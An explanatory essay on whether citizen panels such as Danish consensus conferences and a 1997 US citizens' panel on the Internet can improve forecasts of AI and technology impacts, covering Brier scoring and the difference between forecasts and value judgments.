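# Can citizen deliberation improve forecasts of AI capabilities, or only value judgments?

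## What citizen panels are, and how a forecast differs from a value judgment

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it, usually over several days, and report what they think. Organisers choose members for their diversity or by lot, not for their expertise. Such panels have judged new technologies since the 1980s. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies, juries and similar forums have been held worldwide, on all subjects. Some advocates now want to use them for decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

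For example, when a company finishes training a new model, someone has to decide whether the company should release it. That decision involves at least two questions. One is how likely the model is to enable serious harm, such as by helping someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. The answer is a forecast, a statement about a future fact that people can later check, preferably given as a probability or a number with a date. The other is how much risk is acceptable in return for the good the model would do. The answer is a value judgment, a statement about what is good, fair or acceptable, which no later event can prove right or wrong. Even if the company releases the model and nothing bad happens, a critic who called the release reckless may still have a point.

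A simple model that weather forecasters use makes the split visible. Suppose that holding the model back costs society an amount C in lost benefits, and that releasing it costs L if the harm occurs and nothing if it does not. With a probability of harm p, the expected loss from release is p × L, so holding back makes sense when p is greater than C/L. Now give two people the same forecast of 2%. An investor thinks the harm would be 20 times as bad as the lost benefits, which puts the threshold at 5%, and favours release. A security official thinks it would be 100 times as bad, which puts the threshold at 1%, and wants to hold the model back. No forecaster can settle their quarrel. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, make the same point without the arithmetic: people who accept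 identical forecasts may reach different conclusions, because they bring different aims and tolerances for risk. (C and L have factual parts too, such as how many people would use the model, and some critics doubt that anyone can pull facts and values fully apart.)

AI companies have promised to supply the value judgment but mostly have not done so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable" (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company defines its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that it will accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many thresholds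 relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies instead use capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then find it hard to examine.

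### The main formats

All the formats below use deliberation, a structured discussion in which people hear evidence, give reasons and may change their minds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, distinguishes deliberation from debate, where people try to win, and from giving an opinion without first learning about the subject or listening to others.

In a consensus conference, about 10 to 20 citizens study a technology, question experts in public and write a joint report. According to Involve's *Consensus Conference*, a guide from a British public participation charity, the citizens attend two preparatory weekends and a main event of about three days, and they choose the questions and the witnesses. Britain's first national consensus conference, in November 1994, dealt with plant biotechnology. Its 16 members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a school student,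 according to The Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

A citizens' jury is a small lay panel that hears witnesses over several days and answers a set question. Its members usually have less say over the subject and the witnesses than members of a consensus conference, and the press and public do not normally attend.

A citizens' assembly is usually larger, and a public authority convenes it to get recommendations on a policy problem. The authority typically invites a very large number of randomly selected people, then draws members by lot from those who volunteer, so that the group broadly resembles the population. The members learn, deliberate and draft recommendations, and the authority is supposed to answer each one.

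Participatory technology assessment is the umbrella term for any procedure in which lay citizens help assess a technology's likely effects and desirability. The other three formats all count when their subject is a technology. Such an assessment includes both forecasts of effects and value judgments about desirability, and a panel that discusses them together will tend to write them up in the same paragraph.

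### Three claims, and the evidence each would need

Supporters claim that lay panels make judgments more accurate, catch risks that experts overlooked, and make decisions more legitimate. These three claims are easy to confuse. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) makes a similar distinction, listing separate criteria for whether participation makes a decision more acceptable in practice, brings more information into it, or improves its democratic legitimacy.

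The argument that citizen panels can improve forecasts usually starts from diversity. The OECD cites research in which varied groups make better decisions than uniform ones, and in which diversity matters more than average ability for developing successful ideas. But "better decisions" is a loose term, and developing ideas is a different task from forecasting. To test whether panels improve forecasts, researchers would have to collect probabilities from lay people on questions with checkable answers, and compare them with forecasts from experts or a simple baseline.

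Even that would only measure how accurate lay people are. Testing whether deliberation makes them more accurate requires a different experiment, in which people give their probabilities before and after they talk, while a comparison group gets the same briefing and the same time but no discussion. Without the comparison group, any improvement might come from the briefing. An accurate panel doesn't by itself show that discussion helped, because aggregation (combining many people's estimates into one, for instance by taking the median) can cancel out individual errors even among people who never meet.

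It is harder to check whether a panel has found risks that experts overlooked. Participedia, an online catalogue of citizen projects, quotes one aim of a project on NASA's asteroid plans as gathering insights that "would not otherwise be available to decision-makers". To show that a panel had achieved this, somebody would have to write down the experts' list of risks first, record what the panel added, and then find out whether the additions were real, either because the harm occurred or because the experts, on reflection, accepted the point.

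*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment that partly addresses this question. The researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the control group, three types (worse health, loss of a service or benefit, and breaches of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. Answers were more varied among participants who read stories, and most varied among those who also discussed the stories interactively. Shannon entropy, which rises as answers cover more types more evenly, was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 with stories, and 3.70 with stories and discussion. These values are equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types. Only the discussion group named political harms and violence that technology makes easier.

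So discussion can lengthen a list. This experiment could not have shown whether discussion can also turn up anything that experts had missed, because the 17 types came from a catalogue that other researchers had already published.

A citizen panel's legitimacy is unrelated to its forecasting skill, so a panel can be legitimate and still predict badly. The argument for its legitimacy is that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of selection, and that people are more willing to trust a process that includes others like themselves. The main test is whether people outside the panel, especially those who dislike its conclusion, accept the decision more readily than they would if officials had made it. It would also help to know whether the members resembled the population, understood the trade-offs by the end, and received a response from the authority.

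### How to score a forecast

The usual yardstick comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that works for any event with a clear outcome. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

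Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and wrong one scores 1, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 every time. A single score means little, since a sensible forecaster who says 70% should be on the wrong side three times in ten, so researchers average over many questions. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every number and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

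Brier worried that forecasters would game the system by stating something other than what they believed. Under his score, where lower is better, honest forecasts do best on average. For example, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from saying 0.7, 0.30 from exaggerating to 1.0, and 0.25 from hedging at 0.5. In general, a person with belief p who states f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

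A score also needs to be compared with another score on the same questions. In Brier's own example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the old scale. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The difference between the two scores shows the forecaster's skill. Comparing a lay panel's score on easy questions with an expert's score on hard ones would not show which of them forecasts better.

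This scoring method makes it hard to compare forecasts of rare events. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, and it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025, both close to the perfect score of 0. It would take a very large number of such questions to find out who was better calibrated. This matters a great deal for AI, because the difference between a 1% and a 5% risk can determine whether a model should be released at all.

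### Why most panel reports have no score

Scoring a forecast requires a probability, a date and a resolution rule, which specifies in advance what observation will settle the question. For example, "a 70% chance of rain" can't be scored without a place and a time period.

Panel reports seldom contain forecasts that can be scored. Suppose a panel writes that AI could threaten the privacy of patients. Because of the word "could", no outcome would prove the panel wrong. The panel could instead write that there is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, the national data regulator will have fined at least one hospital for leaking patient records through an AI system. That claim is narrower, but anyone could score it in January 2029.

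Citizen panels have not produced forecasts mostly because nobody asked them to. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which draws on close to 300 cases, sorts 12 models of deliberation by purpose: informed recommendations on policy, citizen opinion on policy, evaluation of ballot measures, and permanent bodies. None of these purposes is forecasting. *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presents the consensus conference as a way to learn citizens' "considered opinions". The Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University runs day-long events for 80 to 100 people, and CSPO's *Participatory Technology Assessment* lists what its staff collect there: ratings of agreement on five- or seven-point scales, rankings, written reasons, observers' notes and recordings. The list includes no probabilities,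 though its items are sensible things to collect for learning what people value and why.

A later reader can still check which warnings in an old report came true. This is worth doing, but it makes the panel look more accurate than it was, because vague wording fits many events and a list of twenty warnings will contain a few hits by luck. Experts have little basis for claiming a better record, though. Sarma and colleagues name a lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main gaps in AI forecasting generally.

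### Capabilities and impacts

A capability forecast predicts what a model will be able to do, for example whether an AI system will complete a software project of several weeks on its own before a given date. An impact forecast predicts how the use of AI will affect people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if developments continue on their present course. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Such forecasts could almost be scored because they include a probability, a threshold and a deadline, but people would surely argue about whether AI had caused the harm.

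Sarma and colleagues treat deployment as a step between AI capability and the transformation of society, and these steps can be far apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Prediction markets have since moved to the 2030s for human-level AI, so neither date is reliable. But the 69-year gap between them is much larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues attribute to question wording, which suggests that respondents saw a machine being able to do the work and people letting it do the work as very different events.

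This matters for lay panels because their members may know something useful about impacts. Capabilities depend on chips, data and training methods, and a bus driver has no obvious advantage over an engineer at an AI company in forecasting them. Impacts also depend on what happens in classrooms, hospital wards and families. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the study of these downstream effects as needing interdisciplinary work and inclusion.

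Some evidence suggests that lay people think of different harms than professionals do. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, collected 119 short stories from news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union about how generative AI might harm the news within five years. The consumers often wrote about well-being, including addiction and depression, which the other two groups rarely mentioned. The developers were the ones who wrote about hacking and other security problems. The researchers asked for plausible stories, not predictions, so the study shows what each group thinks of but doesn't measure how often it is right.

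Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States, 93% of whom had used generative AI. They gave half of them an everyday use of a chatbot and asked what could go wrong. Invented facts came up in 26.7% of the answers and poor output in 27.8%. Few people mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data. Li and colleagues conclude that users notice the failures they encounter themselves.

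That is encouraging if a panel has to foresee what a homework chatbot will do to schools, but less so if it has to consider the release of a frontier model, where much of the worry is about deliberate misuse and faults that ordinary users never see. The survey may understate what people know, since most of the scenarios asked them to imagine being the user, and few people imagine themselves committing a crime. Still, everyday experience probably helps least with the rare and extreme harms that people must weigh when deciding whether to release a model.

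## Danish consensus conferences since 1987

Denmark's panels are the best-known attempt to involve citizens in judging technology. The first met in 1987, so enough time has passed to see whether their expectations came true.

The method came from the "consensus development conference", which Americans developed in 1977 for experts to assess medical technologies (Hendriks 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*). The Danish Medical Research Council copied the idea in 1983. Its conferences had two groups, according to Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark*. An expert group of mostly doctors presented about 15 papers on the first day. A questioning panel of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives prepared questions that evening, put them to the experts the next morning, and then worked into the night on a statement. On the third morning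 the experts could correct factual errors in the statement but not change its conclusions.

This gave the panel real power. At the first conference, on the early detection of breast cancer, the experts supported general mammography screening, but the panel found no evidence that it worked and declined to recommend it. The experts were unhappy, which Jorgensen says often happened when a panel did not back a technology. This disagreement was largely factual, and is probably the closest the Danish record comes to a dispute between a panel and its experts over a checkable claim. It is still unclear who was right, because although Denmark later introduced national screening, researchers still argue about how many lives such programmes save. The panel also included doctors, so this was not a test of lay people.

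The Danish Board of Technology, a public body founded in 1986 amid controversy over biotechnology and information technology, gave the questioning role to ordinary citizens. It kept the division into two groups and most of the timetable, and added two weekends of preparation. Hendriks gives two aims for the change, neither of which requires accurate forecasts: to show policymakers the social context of new technologies, and to stimulate informed public debate.

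### The procedure, step by step

According to the Board's own description of the method, its staff first wrote to a random selection of adults, for example 1,000. The panel itself was not a random sample, because staff chose about 14 of those who wanted to take part, mixing ages, sexes, occupations, levels of education and regions. They also tried to weed out "hidden experts".

A planning committee of about six to eight professionals checked the introductory material, often written by a science journalist, and listed possible expert witnesses. Over two weekends before the conference, the citizens studied the subject, got to know each other, wrote the conference questions and picked experts from the list. This gave them a lot of control over the agenda, but others had already chosen their first reading and the experts they could pick from.

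The conference itself was public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answered the panel's questions in prepared talks. On the second morning, the citizens cross-examined them, and the audience could ask questions too. The panel then withdrew to write. Members had a first draft by late evening, split into small groups to improve the answers, and looked for wording everyone could accept. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) puts the writing time at about 24 hours. On the last day, the citizens presented their report, and the experts could again correct errors of fact but could not change the opinions. The Board sent the report to members of parliament together with the experts' papers.

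At no stage did the procedure require members to write down how likely they thought anything was.

### Gene technology, 1987

The Board's first conference covered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Levidow (2009) reports in *Democratizing agri-biotechnology* that parliament had already passed a law in 1986 banning the release of genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences. The Board timed the conference to coincide with a parliamentary debate.

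Levidow writes that the panel discussed both risks and ethics. One of its main demands was to exclude animals from the national gene technology research programme for 1987 to 1990, and parliament agreed. Levidow mentions no forecasts. The demand may have rested partly on expectations about harm, but people can object to engineering animals even if they are sure it will work safely, and no later event could prove that objection right or wrong.

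The timing did suit a panel that wanted to look ahead. Marris and Joly point out that in 1987 gene technology was young and its direction still fairly open. By the late 1990s, when many other countries held their first conferences on genetically modified food, companies had already made the main technical and commercial decisions. A forecast would have been more useful in 1987 than in the late 1990s, though harder to make.

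### Gene therapy, 1995

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. Doctors first tried it on people in 1990, and by September 1995 expectations were "enormous". That month, the Board asked a lay panel, which had 11 members according to Participedia, whether Denmark should allow it.

The introduction to the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) lists several questions, some of them factual: whether the methods were safe, whether patients could pass the changes on to their children, and whether treatment would be expensive. The document also names the first two as risks, and the panel could have turned all three into forecasts. How to set priorities between patients or treatments is a question of values. Whether to allow gene therapy at all depends on both facts and values.

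The experts told the panel that nobody could patent medical treatments, and cited Danish patent practice. This was correct but too narrow. European patent law did exclude methods of treatment, but it allowed patents on products used in treatment, which in gene therapy could include the modified virus that carries a gene into the cells. American law had no such exclusion. In March 1995, six months before the conference, the US patent office had granted a broad patent on treating patients with cells genetically altered outside the body.

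Anyone predicting the price of gene therapy needed to know this, because a patent holder can charge more. The citizens were unlikely to notice the omission. Discussion can help people use what they have heard, but it can't supply a fact that nobody in the room has mentioned. A patent lawyer with American experience would probably have improved the panel's accuracy more than another day of deliberation.

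### Genetically modified food, 1999

In March 1999 the Board convened 14 citizens to discuss genetically modified food, which was by then reaching Danish supermarkets. The 13 experts included a professor of plant biology, the president of Greenpeace Denmark and the head of patents at a food ingredients company. The panel's report, which Paolo Costantini translated into Italian as the Danish Board of Technology's *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (1999), answers seven questions. The citizens wanted strict regulation but no general ban. Their statements can be sorted like this:

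| Kind of statement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | A switch to modified crops will probably not cut overall pesticide use for now. Benefits may emerge in the long term. |
| Named risks | Genes spread to related wild plants. Unwanted substances build up in the soil. People suffer allergic reactions or toxic effects. A few companies control the market. |
| Value judgments | Ethical aspects deserve the same priority as technical ones. Consumers should be able to choose food that is not modified. |
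| Demands | Limit approvals to seven years and patents to five. Make producers pay into a fund for damage. Label food according to how it was produced. |

The pesticide statement is the best candidate for scoring, but it gives no number or date and could be tested only if farmers switched. The statement about long-term benefits can never be proved wrong, because the panel wrote only that such benefits could not be ruled out.

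The panel seems to have learned about health risks from the experts. It asked them whether modified food could affect fertility or the immune system, and they did not believe it had such effects at present. The panel reported this and left both effects off its list of the most likely risks, which may well have made the list more accurate. It is less clear whether the citizens added risks of their own, because nobody recorded the experts' concerns beforehand.

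The panel also recorded that the experts disagreed strongly, and attributed this partly to ideology. Some experts thought harm was unlikely but could be enormous, and "unlikely" is too vague to guide a decision about such a danger.

### Did parliament listen?

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, studied how the conferences affected parliament and public debate. He surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and polled a representative sample of the public on whether they had heard of the conferences. He concluded that citizen participation should help elected institutions assess technology but not replace them, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate. Such studies are rare (Guston's evaluation of an American panel is another), and Joss measured attention and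 influence, which a panel can gain even if its conclusions are wrong.

Later writers disagree about how much the conferences influenced policy. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* credits them with "unequivocal effects on policy making". Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, find it very hard to identify recommendations that went directly into policy. Besides the decision on animal research, there are two other good candidates. Parliament decided against irradiating food, except dry spices, after a conference in 1989, and the Board credits its conferences with a ban on the use of gene tests in hiring and insurance. But the Board held 22 conferences between 1987 and 2002, and a few matching decisions don't prove that the panels caused them. For instance, parliament had already shown its caution in 1986, the year before the 1987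 conference.

A new government threatened to close the Danish Board of Technology in 2002 and later cut its funding. In 2011 the government dissolved the public Board, and a private foundation took over its work.

### How the panel judged its experts

Members of a consensus conference get most of their facts from expert witnesses, so the accuracy of their report depends heavily on whom they believe. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied which experts persuaded the citizens at a May 2003 conference on environmental economics, which puts prices on environmental gains and losses. He attended the public sessions, read the documents and interviewed the project coordinator. He had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he inferred the experts' influence from the final statement.

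Nine of the 19 experts were economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a sociologist, and representatives of the national ethics council and a conservation group. The Board therefore counted knowledge of ethics and politics as expertise too. But the economists mostly answered the technical questions, while other experts handled the ethical ones.

The panel accepted the economists' methods as a useful tool under certain conditions, but complained of a "narrowly rational view of humans and the world". It wanted sociologists, psychologists and medical experts to help design and check the economists' studies, but did not ask for lay people to do so. The coordinator told Blok that the citizens had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. Some of the economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen.

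Two other experts did much better. One, a well-known natural scientist, talked about ignorance and unknown risks. The other, an environmental sociologist, had experience with the economists' own survey methods, and the panel repeated some of her points almost word for word in its statement. Both could talk about values and also knew the technical details well. Blok judged the ethics council's representative easier to dismiss as vague.

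The sociologist also started an argument about the discount rate, the percentage by which economists shrink future costs and benefits for each year of delay. Damage of 1 million kroner in 50 years counts as 1 million today at a rate of zero, about 228,000 at 3%, and about 54,000 at 6%. She proposed zero, which forced the economists to reveal how much they disagreed with each other. The panel, worried about manipulation, asked for an agreed rate. But the rate depends partly on how much weight people give to future generations, a value judgment that the citizens could have made themselves.

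Blok calls these events "expert dissent conferences" and thinks that exposing such disputes is one of the format's main benefits. A forecaster would also want to know that the experts disagree. But it is worrying that the experts' manner seems to have influenced the citizens so much, since an economist who listens badly may still estimate costs better than an engaging critic. Blok does not mention anyone giving the citizens a record of how accurate the experts' earlier estimates had been, which would have been a better guide.

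### Nobody seems to have checked the panels' expectations

No evaluator appears to have compared the expectations in the Danish panels' reports with later events. Joss studied influence and Blok studied authority. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the format, covers legitimacy, transparency, the quality of deliberation, the treatment of knowledge claims and the resources required, but its criteria do not include forecast accuracy.

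Nobody knows whether the panels predicted developments better than their expert witnesses did, or whether their caution about genetically modified food was wise or excessive. The Board held conferences on the future of the private car in 1993 and on teleworking in 1997, and a researcher could compare what those panels expected with what happened. The 1995 question about the cost of gene therapy can also be answered now, since several gene therapies cost more than $1 million per patient.

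That exercise would still not show the effect of deliberation, because the conferences were not designed to collect members' estimates before and after the discussions.

### What a joint report leaves out

The best-known criticism of the format concerns its goal of consensus. Horst and Irwin cite Felt and Wynne, who ask why agreement should be more useful to policymakers than an account of where people disagree. They also cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who regards conflict as an unavoidable part of democracy and distrusts attempts to eliminate it through discussion. Blok, who is broadly sympathetic to the conferences, thinks consensus may be too ambitious a goal for the controversies that are hardest to resolve.

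A consensus statement can leave out information that matters for forecasting. Suppose two panels of 14 people discuss the chance of serious harm from a new crop. In one, everybody says 5%. In the other, ten people say 1% and four say 30%, an average of about 9%. Both panels could sign the sentence "Serious harm is unlikely but cannot be ruled out". A reader wouldn't learn that four members of the second panel were alarmed, and so couldn't ask them why. Those four might have misunderstood a witness or noticed something the others missed.

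Other formats lose less information than the Danish model. Hendriks also describes German planning cells, in which citizens meet in separate groups of about 25 and the organisers combine the results in a report. One Bavarian project on consumer protection involved 425 people in 18 groups. Hendriks says these reports tend to be more quantitative than those citizens write themselves, but contain fewer qualifications.

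Defenders of the Danish model say critics misunderstand the purpose of the agreement. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, members reach it by working towards a shared understanding rather than by majority vote or bargaining. Horst and Irwin trace this ideal to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician who believed that ordinary people could find the common good by talking together. In this tradition, citizens are supposed to speak for society as a whole, while experts speak for their own fields. Horst and Irwin therefore argue that the conferences should not be judged only by their short-term effect on policy. Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, adds that lay panels do as good a job as an ethicist and have much more political credibility. He worked for the Board, so he was hardly neutral. But his claim is about ethics and credibility,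 and on those a unanimous report from very different people does carry weight.

The defenders can also point out that the panels reported disagreement among the experts. The 1999 panel described it in its opening paragraph, and the Board published the experts' papers alongside the report. But the report did not show disagreement among the citizens. That may be acceptable for a recommendation, since people with different reasons can support the same rule. It is harder to justify for a probability, because the 14 members had no need to agree on one. The Board could have asked each member to write down an estimate privately before the drafting began, and printed the estimates in an appendix. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether a group's agreed number is more accurate than the average of its members' private ones.

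## The 1997 American citizens' panel on the Internet and democracy

In April 1997, fifteen people from the Boston area met at Tufts University for the first consensus conference on the Danish model in the United States, which was called a "citizens' panel". Their topic was "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy", which in practice mostly meant the Internet. Many Americans had never been online. According to Brookings' *Whom to Protect and How*, the share of Americans with a computer at home rose from 15% in 1985 to 60% by the end of the century, so the panel met while the technology was still spreading. Readers today can compare what the panel wanted with what happened.

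### How the panel worked

Several private organisations ran the panel with about $64,000. They included the Loka Institute, a nonprofit that promotes public participation in decisions about science, and a student programme at Tufts. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) gives the fullest account.

Student volunteers phoned about 1,000 random numbers and found 125 people who might take part. Nine of the panelists came from these calls. Staff recruited the other six through posters and community groups to get a mix of races, ages, education and computer experience. One panelist was a computer expert, eight had some knowledge of computers, and six had no experience with them. The organisers acknowledged that the group was probably unusually civic-minded.

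Over two weekends in February and March, the panelists read articles, learned to use the Internet and chose four subjects: access, education, rules about content and standards, and the governance of the new technologies. Staff then contacted about 100 experts, and 16 came to speak. Seven were from companies, four from universities, three from government and two from nonprofits. Six of the 16 also sat on the 12-member steering committee, which reviewed the main background article and recommended the experts, so half the committee both helped select the evidence and supplied some of it.

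The public part ran from 2 to 4 April, just after a record snowstorm that kept the audience small. The panel heard ten hours of testimony over the first two days and deliberated late into the night, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Ordinary Folks Recommend Good Policy*. On the third morning it presented a four-page statement at a press conference. The organisers dropped one step of the Danish process, the joint cross-examination of all the experts, because they couldn't afford to keep many of the experts there.

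The panel was not asked for forecasts. The National Science Foundation (1997), which contributed $15,000, wanted citizens to develop and publicise "informed judgments" about telecommunications. It also wanted the organisers to show that Americans, despite being more diverse, could deliberate as successfully as Europeans, and that others could easily repeat the process.

### Guston's four kinds of impact

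Guston attended the public sessions, and his graduate students interviewed 37 people by phone seven to nine months later. They reached 14 of the 15 panelists and most of the experts and steering committee. He wanted to tell future sponsors what they could expect to get for their effort, and looked for four kinds of impact:

| Kind of impact | What would count | What the interviews found |
|---|---|---|
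| Actual impact | A change in a law, budget, regulation or other public decision | No respondent named one |
| General thinking | A change in how policymakers outside the panel see the issue, or citizen participation | Three congressional staff members learned nothing about telecommunications policy; agencies and foundations showed some interest in further panels |
| Training of knowledgeable personnel | Learning by experts and organisers | 3 of 20 learned something about telecommunications, and 11 of 20 about citizen participation |
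| Interaction with lay knowledge | Learning by panelists and the wider public | 9 of 14 panelists learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications |

The panel had no effect on decisions, for fairly ordinary reasons. Many of the organisers saw it as an experiment, and the panelists heard about upcoming legislation but chose to discuss other things. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law in February 1996, and the regulators' remaining decisions were much more detailed than anything in the panel's statement. Representative Ed Markey, in whose district the panel met, said he hoped others would repeat the process, but two of his staff found the report badly timed.

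The panel had more influence on others who wanted to run panels. Its organisers briefed three federal agencies, and Health Canada later used the panel as an example in a guide to public involvement.

For forecasting, what the experts and organisers learned matters most. They were well placed to recognise anything the panel had noticed about the Internet that specialists had missed, yet only three of them reported learning anything about the Internet. Even those three may not have learned it from the panel, and one credited the experts' talks. Another participant said that such panels are "nice but reveal no special insight". But experts are hardly neutral judges of whether amateurs have taught them something, and many found their existing views confirmed. One who already believed that business had captured technology policy was pleased that the panel favoured the public interest even though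 many of the witnesses came from industry.

The panelists' learning is harder to judge, because Guston relied on their own accounts and reports no test of their knowledge. Richard Sclove, the Loka Institute's founder and one of the organisers, said that they ended up knowing more about telecommunications than the average member of Congress who votes on it. That may well be true, but nobody seems to have tested either group. Some panelists clearly did learn something. Four got online afterwards, two enrolled in computer classes, and one had learned what a "cookie" on a website is. This knowledge is useful, but it is far from enough to predict how the Internet would change politics.

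All 14 said they would be very likely to join another panel. But five were dissatisfied with the final report, and one complained that they had been "rushing in the end".

### The dispute over computers in schools

One of the three people who learned something about telecommunications was a member of the steering committee. After listening to the experts, he concluded that there was no evidence that computers in schools improved learning, and that buying them would waste money. He complained that the panel had "joined the rush to hardwire every school".

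According to Guston, the panelists may not have learned the same fact, may have had a different standard of evidence, or may have accepted the fact and applied a different test of value. The panel therefore did not necessarily get the facts wrong.

Some simple algebra separates the last possibility from the others. Suppose that wiring a school costs C per pupil, that it will improve learning with probability p, and that the improvement would be worth B. Suppose also that familiarity with computers is worth A to the children even if they learn nothing else, for example because poorer children catch up with classmates who have a computer at home. Wiring the school is then worthwhile when

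p × B + A > C

The steering committee member in effect set A at zero and p close to zero, so almost any cost was too high. The panelists could have disagreed with him about p, which is a forecast, and they could have been wrong. Or they could have agreed with him about p but set A higher. For instance, if C is 100, B is 500 and p is 5%, the expected gain in learning is worth 25, so someone who values familiarity with computers at more than 75 should still wire the school.

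Guston doesn't report that anyone asked the panelists whether they would still wire the schools if they knew that learning would not improve. Their answers would have shown whether they were applying different values (yes) or relying on a forecast (no).

The panel may also have had poor evidence. Sclove later conceded that on this subject the panel heard three similar, upbeat presentations by proponents of computers in education and none by a critic. This seems slightly inconsistent with the steering committee member's account. Perhaps the member noticed that the proponents had offered no good evidence, which a newcomer could easily miss. Cross-examination would have been a natural time for a panelist to ask for studies. The Danish panel on gene therapy had a similar problem with patent law.

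Lay panels don't always favour more computers. In March 1998, students at McMaster University in Canada organised a small panel, partly inspired by the one in Boston, on whether every student should have to own a laptop. Its budget was $1,825, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute. The members, who were university staff and students, criticised the proposal and suggested other ways to reach the same goals. However, their question was different from the Boston panel's, and some of them might have had to buy the laptops themselves.

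Later evidence supports the sceptic on test scores. In May 1997, a month after the Boston panel, federal regulators set up a subsidy for school Internet connections under the 1996 law. The share of public school classrooms with Internet access rose from 27% in 1997 to 94% in 2005. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan studied the subsidy in California and found that it greatly increased the number of connected classrooms but had no measurable effect on test scores. The panelists were probably wrong if they expected higher scores, but the study doesn't count against them if they mainly wanted every child to be able to use a computer.

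### The panel's demands and what happened later

Guston and Sclove report several demands from the panel but quote no predictions. Demands often rest on expectations, so a reader can guess at some of the forecasts behind the statement. The second and third columns below are guesses, and the panelists might have rejected them.

| Demand | Possible forecast behind it | Possible value judgment behind it |
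|---|---|---|
| Protect personal privacy on the Internet | Without new rules, organisations will misuse personal data | People should control information about themselves |
| Connect every school and make all children computer literate | Children will need these skills | No child should miss out because of where they live |
| Return a percentage of high-tech companies' earnings to communities and nonprofits | The market alone will leave some people offline | Companies that profit from the technology owe something to the public |
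| Require community involvement in telecommunications policy | Otherwise, policy will mostly serve business | People should have a say in decisions that affect them |

The first two columns also contain the panel's named risks, as far as Guston and Sclove report them: loss of privacy and unequal access.

The privacy forecast did well. In 2018, for example, Facebook said that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users. But the panel deserves little credit for foresight, because people in the industry had the same worry. *Privacy, Access and Equity, Democracy, and Networked Interactive Media* (Greenbaum and Ticoll, 1997) treated privacy, access and education as the main challenges, and Greenbaum worked for the telephone company Bell Atlantic. The agenda of a forum on federal information policy at the Library of Congress that year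 also included access, along with software for filtering online content (FLICC, *Clear Signals?*, 1997).

The forecast about access was less accurate, though partly right. In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 93% of American adults used the Internet, but almost a quarter had no broadband at home. Most people got online without the levy on high-tech earnings that the panel wanted. Telephone companies did pay into a federal fund for access, but the 1996 law already required that.

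Later events could not show whether communities should have had more say. Whether policy mostly served business is partly a factual question, but people would disagree about how to measure it.

This comparison favors the panel, because anyone who reconstructs its forecasts now already knows how things turned out. Explicit predictions leave less room for hindsight. *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), a retrospective assessment, has headings for the claims that the Internet would be text driven and that current copyright laws would not apply to it. Neither heading includes a date or a probability, but each specifies an outcome. Online video has made the claim about text look badly wrong.

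### Can a panel go beyond its experts?

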